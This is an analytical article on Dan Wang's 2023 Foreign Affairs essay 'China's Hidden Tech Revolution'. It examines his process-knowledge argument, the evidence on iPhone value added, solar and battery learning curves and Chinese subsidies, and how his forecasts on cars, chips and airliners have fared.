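# Dan Wang's 2023 Foreign Affairs essay "China's Hidden Tech Revolution"

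## What is the essay, and what was it arguing against?

*China's Hidden Tech Revolution* (2023) is an essay by Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology, on how China became a major technological power and why the United States has struggled to respond. *Foreign Affairs* published it online on 28 February 2023 and in print in the March/April issue (volume 102, number 2), starting on page 65. It shared the cover of that issue, titled *Innovation Power*, with essays by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the economist Lant Pritchett.

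Wang argues that China's technological strength comes from its factories and owes little to its laboratories. Since the early 1990s, Chinese workers have gone from making toys and textiles to making smartphones, and they, their managers and their suppliers have become very good at production. American firms, meanwhile, closed plants and lost much of that skill. Wang warns that unless the United States relearns how to make things, its scientists will keep founding industries that Chinese firms come to dominate.

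Wang calls this skill process knowledge. It is the practical ability to make things, which people learn by doing and carry with them, and nobody can fully write it down or build it into a machine. Someone who has never cooked will probably ruin an omelet, even with a fine kitchen and a perfect recipe.

In early 2023 Wang was the technology analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, an economic research firm based in Hong Kong and Beijing. He had lived in China since 2017, first in Hong Kong, then in Beijing and Shanghai. Wang (2022) described his job as working out what Chinese technology could do and how quickly it was improving. Outside the firm's clients, people knew him mostly for the long letter he published on his website at the end of each year. The economist Noah Smith called the letters "required reading" in his introduction to *Dan Wang, China specialist*, an interview on his blog Noahpinion.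 Wang's book on China came out in 2025.

### Washington in 2022

The essay appeared a few months after the United States made its largest moves yet in the technology contest with China. In the summer of 2022 Congress passed the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor production and scientific research, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy and electric vehicles. Both are industrial policy, meaning that the government uses tools such as subsidies, cheap credit or tariffs to build up chosen industries. In October the Biden administration added sweeping export controls (government limits on selling certain goods abroad), which cut Chinese firms off from advanced chips and the tools for making them.

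Wang calls the two laws major steps forward, but he argues that too much of the money and attention goes to advancing the scientific frontier and too little to the workers and suppliers who turn a discovery into a product. This criticism is slightly at odds with his view that the same laws are helping America recover ground in producing chips and renewable equipment. It makes most sense as a point about the workforce, since a subsidy can pay for a factory but doesn't by itself supply experienced workers.

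Wang is more doubtful about the export controls. He grants that they could throw Chinese firms into turmoil. But those firms used to avoid Chinese chips because American ones were better, and once Washington cut off the American chips, they had a reason to help domestic suppliers improve.

### Three beliefs Wang disputes

Much of American policy had rested on the idea that China rose by copying and stealing. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington had for decades seen China as good at imitation, slow to innovate and dependent on Western technology.

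Wang accepts that technology theft, and China's practice of making foreign companies hand over technology to do business there, helped some Chinese industries. He thinks the United States is right to push back, but argues that these practices don't explain enough of China's technological progress. Protection from foreign competition helped the search company Baidu, which grew up behind China's internet censorship system, but it also sheltered Chinese carmakers for years without producing a world-class one. Subsidies have a similarly poor record. Wang cites a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, which found that Chinese firms receiving subsidies tended to have lower productivity growth.

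The comparison of Baidu with the carmakers shows that protection isn't sufficient for success, but not whether the successful firms could have managed without protection. Wang offers even less argument on theft, saying only that it cannot account for China's position in batteries, hydrogen and artificial intelligence. An article in The American Interest, a magazine of politics and foreign affairs, similarly argued that neither stolen intellectual property nor forced transfers had been the main driver of China's growth.

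State planning is the other obvious explanation, and the best-known example is Made in China 2025, the government's 2015 plan to reach set targets in ten advanced manufacturing sectors by 2025. The targets were strikingly precise, with one advisory document calling for Chinese chip output to equal between 49.10 and 75.13 percent of the domestic market in 2030. In *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021), an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, Wang described the plan at length and concluded that such programmes had failed in the areas the state cared about most, chips and aircraft, and that private firms had often succeeded in spite of officials. In 2023 he gives the state more credit, listing government support among the ingredients of China's manufacturing strength, along with a deep pool of labour and dense clusters of suppliers. He also argues that solar subsidies, though wasteful, drew in enough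 firms to start a brutal competition, which the strongest survived.

Wang also disputes the belief that whoever leads in science will lead in industry. The United States led in both after the Second World War, in computers, aviation and other fields. His counterexample is solar power, where most of the early innovations came from the United States but Chinese firms now dominate nearly every stage of production. One industry is not enough to refute a general rule, and Wang also gives examples that support it. The United States still leads in aircraft engines and chipmaking equipment, which both require engineers to combine several sciences, and it produced better Covid vaccines than China did. He therefore rejects the strong claim that scientific leadership leads more or less automatically to industrial leadership.

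Wang argues mainly against the belief that a rich country can safely send its manufacturing abroad. That belief rests on the smiling curve, which the Taiwanese electronics entrepreneur Stan Shih described in the 1990s. The curve plots the profit at each stage of a technology product, from research and design through manufacturing to marketing. It is high at both ends and low in the middle, like a smile. On this reasoning, a firm that wants good margins should design and sell its products and pay another company to make them. Apple does this and became the world's most valuable company.

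Wang accepts the curve as a description of profits. His objection is that American companies took it too far as a guide to what was worth keeping, and he connects this to the loss of around five million US manufacturing jobs since 2000, roughly a quarter of the total, and with them the skills of machinists, managers and product designers. (He allows that automation accounts for part of the decline.)

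Wang cites the iPhone as evidence that firms in the low-margin middle can move into more valuable work. The relevant measure is value added, the part of a product's cost or price that a firm or country contributes after subtracting what it bought from others. A factory that buys $380 of parts and makes a $400 phone has added $20. When Apple began making iPhones in China in 2007, China contributed only assembly labour, less than 4 percent of the value added. By the time of the essay, according to Wang, the Chinese share had risen above 25 percent because Chinese firms had started making acoustic parts, charging modules and battery packs. The smiling curve shows where the money is at a given moment, but not whether firms in the middle might learn to do more profitable work.

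### Where China led and lagged in early 2023

Wang argued that China was winning in some areas but not everywhere. Some of his assessments quickly became outdated.

Wang puts China clearly ahead in solar equipment and in large batteries for electric vehicles. Its solar panels were the cheapest and most efficient on the market, and CATL, founded only in 2011, had become the world's biggest manufacturer of these batteries. China also led in building ultrahigh-voltage power lines, high-speed rail and 5G mobile networks. In the electronics supply chain, he rates it level with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In advanced machine tools, such as robotic arms and hydraulic pumps, it was catching up with European and Japanese firms.

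Wang also places China at the forefront of artificial intelligence and quantum computing, but these are the least supported entries on his list. He gives no evidence for the claim about artificial intelligence, and his example for quantum technology is an encrypted satellite link, which involves communication rather than computing.

Wang also describes China's weaknesses in semiconductors. Chinese firms were at least five years behind TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, in making logic chips, the processors inside digital devices. They were further behind in the tools. China relied overwhelmingly on foreign lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and on foreign instruments for checking quality. It had barely begun to develop software for designing the most advanced chips. Chinese firms did better in phone chip design and some kinds of memory.

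China had also struggled to build airliners. The state-owned manufacturer COMAC had received an estimated $71 billion in government funding, but fifteen years after its founding it was only starting to produce its first commercial jet, which used Western engines and avionics. Wang adds that China had few global brands, had not invented a new category of consumer electronics, as Japan did with the digital camera, and could not compete with Europe and the United States in cars.

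Wang soon qualified the entry on cars. In March 2023, he noted in his *2022 letter* that China had slightly overtaken Germany as a car exporter in 2022. Much of the growth came from Tesla's plant in Shanghai, but he still counted it as a sign of Chinese manufacturing prowess.

### Where the idea came from

Wang had been writing about process knowledge for about five years, and at first it had little to do with China. He set out the idea in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, an essay on his website. *The definition of technology matters for tech policy and growth*, a Technology Liberation Front blog post dated 2 August 2018, described the essay as new and urged policymakers to read it.

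In that earlier essay, Wang divides technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge, and argues that people fixate on tools and instructions because they are easy to see and count. He would rather treat a new machine or patent as a sign that the people behind it have become more skilled. The essay already contains much of the 2023 piece, including the cooking analogy, the appeal to the former Intel chief Andy Grove, and the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "communities of engineering practice". But Wang wanted Americans to imitate Germany, where older workers had impressed him with their sense of duty to train younger ones.

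In his letter for 2019, Wang's example is China instead of Germany. He begins by describing Chinese technology as fragile and built on American components, then explains why he is optimistic anyway. He argues that Chinese workers do most of the learning because they make most of the world's goods. He also cites an unnamed academic estimate that China's share of the iPhone rose from 4 to 25 percent, so the figure he gave as current in 2023 was at least three years old.

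The 2019 version is also much more tentative. Wang calls the argument a hypothesis, admits that it is "theoretical and a priori", and lists ways it could fail: workers might never understand their machines well enough to build the next generation, policy might blunt competition at home, or labour might stay so cheap that nobody develops first-rate robots. In *Foreign Affairs*, he drops most of this caution and presents manufacturing as the most important factor in China's rise. Solar panels and batteries had strengthened his case by then, though the worries about tools still largely applied to the chip industry.

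Between the two versions, Wang wrote mostly about American sanctions. In his letter for 2020, he argued that restrictions on Huawei and other companies were pushing private firms into the state's campaign for self-sufficiency. His 2021 article, *China's Sputnik Moment*, makes the same argument at greater length and gives little more than a sentence to the skills of the manufacturing workforce. The 2023 essay focuses on the workforce instead and treats sanctions as a side point.

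In his *2022 letter*, which also summarised the essay, Wang predicted that China's economic growth would slow to near American rates and that success in particular technologies would not make up for the slowdown. He also told Foreign Policy in an interview that he did not regard China's technological rise as inevitable.

### Hard technology and the consumer internet

Readers of Wang's annual letters may expect the essay to include one of his favourite complaints. For years he had objected to treating social networks, games and shopping apps as the height of technology, and had ranked them well below "hard" technology such as chips, machinery, materials and energy equipment. In his *2018 letter*, he wished that people would get more excited about industrial firms and less about consumer internet companies. A year later he thought it plausible that Facebook and its Chinese counterpart Tencent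 were a net loss for technological development, because they distracted their users and drew clever people away from fields like semiconductor manufacturing. In his 2020 letter, he called the prestige of the consumer internet a "marketing trick" that California had pulled off. He remarked in his *2021 letter* that he had made the complaint in nearly every letter.

Very little of this appeared in *Foreign Affairs*. *China's Sputnik Moment* counts consumer internet services among China's most impressive technological achievements, alongside renewable energy, electronics and industrial equipment. The 2023 essay mentions internet firms in two places, the passage on Baidu and protectionism and another where Wang says that China remains strong in the digital economy and points to TikTok's competition with Facebook.

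In his letters, Wang had some sympathy for a government that cracked down on Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi because it wanted its best graduates to make semiconductors instead of apps, although he worried about its methods. In the essay, he treats the crackdown only as a handicap and argues that the sector is doing well in spite of it.

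## How is making things supposed to produce technological leadership?

Wang's explanation of China's rise begins with foreign companies. Japan kept its market mostly closed during its postwar growth, but China let foreign manufacturers in and learned from them. Caterpillar, General Electric and Tesla became large employers there, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Pegatron ran the factories that make most of Apple's products. Wang thinks China retaliated so little against American companies during Donald Trump's trade war partly because Beijing knew the value of what these firms were teaching. *Process knowledge to build manufacturing capabilities* (2025), a blog post on Wang's later book and Patrick McGee's *Apple in China*, likewise credits Apple and other Western multinationals with passing on know-how and building up the industries around their factories.

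### From phones to batteries, drones and solar panels

Workers and managers then take what they have learned to Chinese firms. Wang's best example is the electric-car battery. Making one takes around a dozen steps, and each depends on an almost perfect handoff from the one before. Chinese engineering managers already knew how to run such a process from their work in consumer electronics.

Wang uses the omelet analogy to show why a company can't simply buy this ability. The kitchen stands for machinery and the recipe for blueprints and patents, all of which are for sale, but the cook's practice is not. His earlier essay, *How Technology Grows*, gives examples from chipmaking, such as how to store silicon wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much current to use at each stage. It also describes the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan, a wooden building that its caretakers tear down and rebuild every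 twenty years so that the older generation can teach the younger one how to build it.

Know-how spreads more easily in an industrial cluster, where factories, suppliers, engineers and investors in related trades are close together and exchange people and ideas. Wang's example is Shenzhen, where mass production of the iPhone began in 2007. Research labs there stood right next to factories, so an engineer with an idea for a new device could find parts, designers and experienced workers nearby. Components were also getting much cheaper. Shenzhen took a leading position in drones, which need cameras and batteries, and in virtual reality headsets, which need screens.

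Subsidies then draw too many firms into an industry and set off the brutal competition that Wang describes in solar. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a report to Congress, describes much the same process, in which firms repeatedly cut costs and prices, and survivors such as the carmaker BYD then do well abroad. The commission credits subsidies and other state help much more than Wang does.

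Finally, the survivors improve the product by making it in huge numbers, which is why Wang credits factories with China's innovations.

Wang's most detailed example is solar power. In 2010 China's cabinet, the State Council, named solar a "strategic emerging industry", and subsidies and new companies followed. The companies could hire from a large skilled workforce and use know-how from the electronics industry. They learned the basics of solar cells, then found better ways to make them, while overcapacity drove out the weaker firms. Soon their panels were better and cheaper than American and German ones. Wang attributes the fall in solar costs over the following decade mainly to more efficient production.

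Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Wang names no manager or company that carried skills from electronics into solar. The starting date is also doubtful. In *How America Can Create Jobs* (2010), former Intel chief Andy Grove recalls that the year before, he asked four solar firms near his California home where they got their panels. All the panels came from China. The 2010 decision may have enlarged the Chinese solar industry, but it can't have started it.

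### What America lost

Wang argues that the United States went through the same process in reverse. Companies followed the smiling curve and gave up production. The country lost roughly five million jobs and the know-how that went with them, so it had no workforce ready to build solar technology when the industry emerged. President Obama put tariffs on Chinese panels in 2012, but American producers still couldn't compete. By 2022 the country was importing $8 billion of solar technology, much of it from Chinese companies with factories in Southeast Asia.

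The cause of the job losses matters more to this argument than Wang acknowledges. Quartz's *The epic mistake about manufacturing that's cost Americans millions of jobs* describes analysts who blamed automation far more than trade. A factory that replaces half its workers with robots still has engineers who learn from running the robots, while a factory that closes has nobody left to learn. The same number of lost jobs could therefore mean a modest or very large loss of skill.

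Early in the Covid pandemic, American firms struggled to switch their production lines to face masks and cotton swabs, while Chinese manufacturers retooled quickly. Wang blames the American firms' trouble on lost process knowledge. But he also calls these products uncomplicated, and making simpler products should require less rare skill. A shortage of suitable machines or materials would explain the trouble about as well.

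His other case is Apple's attempt to make desktop computers in Texas after 2012, which struggled for lack of nearby component suppliers. Reisinger (2019), in *Now We Know Why Apple Had Trouble Mass Producing the Mac Pro*, summarised New York Times reporting on what went wrong. Apple needed thousands of small screws, but its machine shop could make only 1,000 a day. Apple eventually ordered screws from China, and the computer went on sale months late. The shop knew how to make the screws, but Texas didn't have enough suppliers to make large numbers of them at short notice, so the story is better evidence for the value of clusters than for the value of individual skill.

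### What Wang would do about it

Wang wants American policymakers to give mass production as much importance as invention. He asks for better training in advanced manufacturing, at local colleges as well as elite universities, and for an end to the frequent cost overruns in American infrastructure projects. Much as China did with Apple, he would also court foreign firms that have expertise American firms have lost. Washington had already invited Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies to build chip factories, and Wang would welcome them for batteries and electronics too.

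Wang acknowledges that the United States can't beat China in most high-volume manufacturing, because it has a smaller population and higher wages, and the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency makes American goods more expensive. He thinks it should choose industries where it has a plausible advantage, including biotech, chipmaking equipment, aircraft engines and perhaps part of the electronics supply chain. He adds electrolyzers, the machines that extract hydrogen from water, because he fears the United States will lose that industry to China as it did solar panels.

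Wang also concedes that the new factories would employ few people because their lines would be highly automated. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, since if know-how depends on a large, experienced workforce, a factory with few workers shouldn't generate much of it. Wang could answer that a small number of engineers and technicians do most of the important learning. But then the size of China's skilled workforce, which he calls the country's most significant technological achievement in two decades, would matter less than he thinks.

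### Grove, DeLong and the workshops of Bologna

Much of the argument comes from Grove, whom Wang quotes. Grove complained that Americans love the inventor in the garage and neglect the next phase, which he called scaling, when a company works out the details of a design, builds factories and hires thousands of people. His account of batteries is close to Wang's, but it describes how the United States fell behind. American companies stopped making consumer electronics around 1980, so they had no reason to make the batteries for them. The companies that did make those batteries learned enough to supply laptops and then cars. Grove wrote that the United States had broken "the chain of experience" and doubted that its battery makers would ever catch up.

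Unlike Wang, Grove worried most about jobs, and pointed out that for every Apple employee in the United States, ten people in China were working on Apple's products. He proposed taxing goods made with offshored labour and giving the proceeds to companies that expanded in America. He was willing to risk a trade war over it. Wang proposes no such tax and expects few jobs. In *Why Andy Grove Is Wrong About Job Growth* (2010), the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa had already accepted Grove's point that American industry was losing its knowledge of how to scale, while rejecting the tax, which he thought would only revive the Smoot-Hawley tariff of the 1930s.

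Wang applies DeLong's phrase "communities of engineering practice" to China's clusters. *Globalization*, a post for the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, uses the phrase for the surroundings that make experienced factory workers so productive. In *No. NAFTA Didn't Kill American Manufacturing Employment*, DeLong (2017) called the proper nurturing of such communities his biggest "weasel-phrase", a placeholder for an argument he believed was necessary but had not yet worked out. Wang took up the term in 2018. In his 2023 essay, he supplies some of the missing argument, particularly on how people carry skills between firms, but says much less about how a government would deliberately nurture such a community.

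Older research on industrial districts, small regions full of little firms in the same trade, covers this in more detail. Henry Farrell (2025), a political scientist and friend of Wang's, recalled in a review of Wang's book *Breakneck* how he interviewed makers of packaging machinery around Bologna in the late 1990s. Most of the founders had been apprentices or employees at another firm, seen a way to improve on what they knew, and set up on their own. One of them explained how hard it was to build a machine that reliably staples the thread to a teabag. Farrell thinks there are a great many problems of this type and that Chinese firms are very good at solving them.

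The knowledge in these districts was partly a product of the market, but nobody could buy it. Local institutions and habits sustained it, and political parties in some regions had helped build them. Farrell therefore doubts that ambitious building projects alone would restore process knowledge in America, since they create demand for skill but not the institutions that sustain it. He adds that neither the Italian districts nor the German apprenticeship system works as well as it used to. Bologna's entrepreneurs were already complaining in the 1990s that young people would rather study media relations.

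### The learning curve

Economists have a formal version of learning by doing, which Wang does not use in the essay. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) traces it to a 1936 study of aircraft production by T. P. Wright. If C(1) is the cost of the first unit, then the cost of the nth is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where a larger b means that costs fall faster. Every time total past production doubles, the cost falls by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), which economists call the learning rate. The formula is still in everyday use: *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants.

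Suppose the first unit costs $100 and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20 percent. A firm that has made 1,024 units has doubled its output ten times, so its unit cost is about $11. A firm that has made 32 units has doubled its output only five times, so its unit cost is about $33. The less experienced firm pays about three times as much to make the same product, even if its own scientists invented it.

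The same arithmetic shows how a latecomer can catch up. If both firms make another 1,024 units, the leader's cost falls to about $8.60 and the latecomer's to about $10.60, which closes most of the gap. The latecomer has to stay in business while selling those units against a rival with much lower costs, and a government can pay to keep it going. China did this with batteries. From 2016, it subsidized only electric cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, which gave CATL and BYD orders and therefore production experience.

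In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of that experience on battery costs. They inferred the costs from electric car prices in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020, then separated the effect of experience from those of general technical progress, economies of scale and material prices. They found a learning rate of 9.2 percent. At that rate, the less experienced firm's costs in the example would be about 60 percent higher than the leader's, which is still a serious handicap. According to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford summary of the study, experience accounted for 42 percent of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide technical advances for 34 percent. This is good evidence for Wang's argument on batteries, although more than half of the fall had other causes.

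Simpler estimates are much less reliable. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when production grows at a steady exponential rate, a learning curve is hard to tell apart from a plain trend over time. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a model that includes only production attributes savings from research to experience. Wang's argument depends on separating what factories contribute from what laboratories contribute, so a chart of solar prices falling as output rises can't show whether he is right.

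A lead on the learning curve protects a country only if the knowledge stays there. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20 percent. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a chip made by a competitor, but it learned just as much from a foreign competitor as from a domestic one. Experience with one generation of chips also did little to lower the cost of the next, which counts against the idea that skills transfer readily to new products.

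More recent work on chips supports Wang more. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a learning rate of around 22 percent and found that a chip factory's experience with one technology does help it with others. They too found that learning crosses borders, but they argue that this is largely because companies choose to share it through investment, licensing and joint research, which they can also refuse to do. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier.

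Wang's account suggests that know-how can move between countries. Apple and its contractors brought it to China, and his plan to court Asian manufacturers assumes that they could bring some of it to America. Goldberg (2024) noted that TSMC's new plant in Arizona was reportedly on schedule, contrary to many predictions.

### Skill, or whatever makes industries succeed?

Wang uses "process knowledge" in two senses. In the omelet passage it means skills that people can learn only by doing, but near the start of the essay he defines it as "the capacity to scale up whole new industries". He claims that process knowledge explains China's success in solar. In the first sense, that claim could be wrong, since a country might have plenty of skilled workers and still fail. In the second sense, it is close to a tautology, because any country that has scaled up a new industry must have had the capacity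 to do so.

To avoid circular reasoning, one would have to measure skill separately from success, which Wang admits is difficult. He suggests looking at the workforce's general experience and at the growth of clusters with varied industries. Experience is a reasonable gauge, at least if it is measured before the new industry takes off, but clusters are a poor one because a thriving cluster is among the things that process knowledge is supposed to explain.

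Without a separate measure, it is also hard to rule out the rival explanation that firms get their know-how from the machines they buy. In *How Technology Grows*, Wang discusses an essay by Willy Shih, who argued that most process knowledge is now built into tools. Wang replied that any firm with enough money can buy the same advanced machines, yet industries such as chips and aviation remain concentrated in a few countries. That is a fair point about chips and aircraft, but solar may be different. Grove mentions a Silicon Valley company that was selling nearly ten times as many machines for making solar films to China as to American manufacturers, so Chinese firms may have bought a good part of their know-how with the equipment. Comparing firms that have the same machines but differently experienced managers would help separate the two explanations, but Wang doesn't offer such a comparison.

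## Do the essay's facts and forecasts hold up?

Wang's caution about Chinese chips, airliners and jet engines has held up well, but his low opinion of Chinese cars has not. The iPhone figures that open the essay show less than he suggests.

### The iPhone figures

The essay's iPhone figures match the work of Yuqing Xing, an economist in Tokyo who adds up the cost of the parts in dismantled phones. In *How the iPhone Widens US Trade Deficits with China* (2011), Xing put China's share of the iPhone 3G's $178.96 manufacturing cost at $6.50, or 3.6 percent, all of it for assembly. In *How the iPhone Widens the US Trade Deficit with China* (2019), Xing found that Chinese firms contributed $104 of the iPhone X's $409.25 manufacturing cost, or 25.4 percent.

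Wang gets the percentages right but is imprecise about the dates. The 3.6 percent Chinese share is for a phone on sale in 2009, not the first iPhones of 2007. The share of more than 25 percent that he gives for "today" is for the iPhone X, which came out in late 2017, more than five years before he wrote the essay. He also writes that the trend has "only accelerated" with the latest models, but Xing's studies don't cover them.

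Almost two-thirds of the $104 came from parts that Wang doesn't mention. The stainless steel frame and glass back cost $53 together, and the circuit boards cost $15. Assembly added $4.50, which leaves $31.50 for everything else, including the speakers, charging parts and battery pack that Wang gives as examples of sophisticated components. Dongshan Precision, the Chinese circuit-board supplier, got much of that business by buying the American company that made the boards. Xing describes the Chinese firms' work as "non-core" because the processor, memory and display came from elsewhere.

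Xing's figure includes the whole price that Apple pays a Chinese supplier, without subtracting what the supplier bought abroad, so it is higher than value added in the strict sense. In *The guts of an Apple iPhone show exactly what Trump gets wrong*, Dedrick, Linden and Kraemer (2019) calculated that China earned $8.46 of the iPhone 7's $237.45 factory cost, or 3.6 percent, from assembly labour and a battery. They expected newer models to look similar. The iPhone 7 came out a year before the iPhone X, and China's real share is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in that time, so much of the difference must come from the different methods.

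The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei has also calculated the Chinese share of several iPhones' value, working with Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo research firm that takes phones apart. Display Daily's *iPhone 12 teardown showcases South Korean parts makers* reports that Chinese parts made up less than 5 percent of the iPhone 12's value. Asia Business Daily's *Opening the iPhone 15... 30% of its components are 'Made in Korea'* reports that Nikkei put the Chinese share of the iPhone 15 Pro Max's $558 in components at 2.5 percent, down from 3.8 percent for the iPhone 14.

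Nikkei's figures cover components and not assembly, but adding the assembly fee would raise them by only about one percentage point. The frame and glass matter much more. They account for half of Xing's Chinese total, so a count that omits them or credits them to another country will produce a much smaller Chinese share. The gap between 25.4 percent and 2.5 percent is therefore not good evidence that China's role collapsed. Within Nikkei's own series, though, the Chinese share fell, whereas Wang described it as accelerating. One Chinese setback was a manufacturing failure. The display maker BOE was due to supply screens for the iPhone 15 but couldn't make the hole for the front camera, and Samsung got the orders.

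Xing and Huang (2021), in *Value captured by China in the smartphone GVC*, found that China accounted for a much smaller share of production cost in Chinese-brand phones than in the iPhone X, at 15.5 percent for a Xiaomi phone and 16.7 percent for an OPPO phone. But China captured 41.7 and 45.3 percent of those phones' retail prices, against 10.4 percent for the iPhone X. China earned much more by owning a brand than by making a larger part of another company's phone, as the smiling curve predicts.

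### Why solar panels got cheaper

Wang attributes the fall in solar costs to manufacturing innovations in China rather than scientific breakthroughs. To separate such causes, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik built a model in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* that breaks a panel's cost into measurable factors, such as cell efficiency. They calculated how much each factor contributed to the fall in cost, then traced the changes to research and development, economies of scale or learning by doing. MIT News gives the example of better production processes that left fewer defective cells.

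From 1980 to 2012, public and private research and development contributed most. After 2001, economies of scale became nearly as important. Learning by doing contributed less than either.

This weakens Wang's argument but doesn't refute it, because he was writing mainly about the years after 2012, when China dominated production, and because companies do some of their research close to the factory floor. But economies of scale differ from process knowledge, since a bigger plant can spread its fixed costs over more panels even if its workers learn nothing. The study supports the view that production became more important over time, but it doesn't show that skilled workers were the main reason.

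### Can wasteful subsidies work?

The study Wang cites on subsidies is Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, which covers companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Since 2007 these companies have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. The total rose from $4 billion to $29 billion over the period. The researchers sorted the payments by purpose, using a language model and manual checks, and then estimated each firm's productivity with an equation of this form for each industry:

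log(sales) = α + β log(workers) + γ log(assets) + δ log(materials) + ε

The last term, ε, measures productivity as the part of a firm's sales that its inputs don't explain. The researchers compared it with the subsidies the firm received that year and the two years before, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in a given year.

They found that subsidies tended to go to larger and more profitable but less productive firms. Firms that received more had slightly lower productivity afterward. The effect was statistically significant but, in the researchers' words, "very modest", a qualification that Wang leaves out. Even subsidies for research or new equipment didn't raise productivity significantly. One reason, interviews suggested, is that many firms hire brokers to find and win subsidies, and may take the money without changing their plans.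 Subsidies did slightly raise employment, at least for a while, which fits the theory that officials care about jobs as well as efficiency.

The data exclude unlisted companies, which are the vast majority of Chinese firms, and leave out cheap loans, tax breaks, discounted land and protection from competitors. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, so it can't show that the subsidies caused the lower productivity.

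Another problem with using the study to judge Chinese industrial policy as a whole is that it measures each firm against the average for its own industry. A government can be bad at choosing firms and still succeed in building an industry. If subsidies drew hundreds of firms into solar and the competition made all of them better, the average would rise and the method would miss most of the gain. Wang's reply to the critics depends on this possibility, because he argues that wasteful subsidies set off the competition that made solar firms strong.

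Newer research on solar supports Wang. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) used data from 2004 to 2020 to compare Chinese cities that adopted solar subsidies with combinations of other cities chosen to match their earlier trends. They found that subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for buyers. In their model of the whole industry, which allowed for subsidized firms merely taking business from other cities, the subsidies accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues. The benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost by 65 percent, or by about twice that margin with environmental benefits included.

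These results are more favorable to the subsidies than Wang's description is. They give less support to his contrast between factories and laboratories, because innovation subsidies gave the best return for the money. In a 2026 summary, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues credit both innovation and learning by doing with lowering solar costs.

The calculation also leaves out possible harm to innovation. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that cheap Chinese panels undermined promising alternative solar technologies. If so, the world got cheaper versions of the existing panel but lost designs that might have become better. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what those technologies would have cost if they had been mass-produced.

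Success in solar doesn't show that Chinese industrial policy works everywhere. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) compared listed firms that the plan targeted with other listed firms. Targeted firms seemed to receive more innovation subsidies, but the paper found little evidence that they spent more on research, filed more patents or became more productive or profitable.

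### China's record since 2023

In November 2025, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission assessed the plan more favourably. In *Made in China 2025*, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) concluded that China had broadly met its targets in about half of the ten sectors. It did well in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines, ships and space equipment, and fell short in chips and aviation. Progress in new materials was hard to measure, but Chinese sources were generally disappointed. This assessment differs from Branstetter and Li's partly because it uses different measures. The targets mostly concern market share and new products, and a company can gain market share while losing money.

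China's successes and failures fit Wang's theory fairly well. China struggled where progress depends on basic research and succeeded where it comes from improvements on the factory floor. But Blaugher and colleagues also give other reasons, including subsidies, protected markets and technology transfer. China started its high-speed rail industry by making foreign companies share their technology with Chinese partners in exchange for contracts, and its nuclear industry drew on American reactor designs, some of them stolen. Wang accepts that such methods helped some industries, but these examples suggest that he gives them too little weight.

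The essay has held up worst on cars, where Wang wrote that China had been unable to compete with Europe and the United States. By 2024 Chinese brands had 62 percent of the world market for electric vehicles, including hybrids. BYD sold about 69,000 of these vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024, and in April 2025 it outsold Tesla in Europe for the first time. But most of these sales were in China, and intense competition left most Chinese electric-car and battery companies unprofitable.

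The carmakers' success also weakens Wang's argument that protection doesn't produce world-class companies. He had used them as evidence for it. But Blaugher and colleagues count protection among the reasons for China's success in electric cars, because tariffs and subsidy rules kept foreign-made ones at a disadvantage while domestic producers grew. Wang could fairly answer that decades of protection did little for Chinese petrol cars, and that the breakthrough came only when carmakers could draw on China's skill in batteries. The two explanations are compatible, but protection now looks more useful than it did in 2023.

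Wang was right that Chinese firms were gaining ground in machine tools, though they started far behind. Their share of China's market for industrial robots rose from 18 percent in 2015 to 52 percent in 2024. Their share of its market for the most advanced computer-controlled machine tools doubled between 2018 and 2022, but only to 16 percent. The only Chinese-owned company among the world's top five robot makers is Kuka, a German firm that the appliance maker Midea bought in 2016.

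**Airliners and engines.** Wang's scepticism about Chinese airliners was justified, and so was his confidence in the American lead in engines. COMAC delivered its first C919 airliner in December 2022, and the plane first flew commercially in May 2023. The company delivered 13 in 2024, enough for 7 percent of Chinese demand. At that rate, filling its 1,061 reported orders would take about 80 years. The C919 burns more fuel than its rivals and has a shorter range, and only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders. European regulators don't expect to certify it before 2028. As of late 2025, the C919's planned Chinese engine had not been tested on the aircraft. COMAC has had more success with a smaller regional jet, which airlines in Laos and Vietnam now fly.

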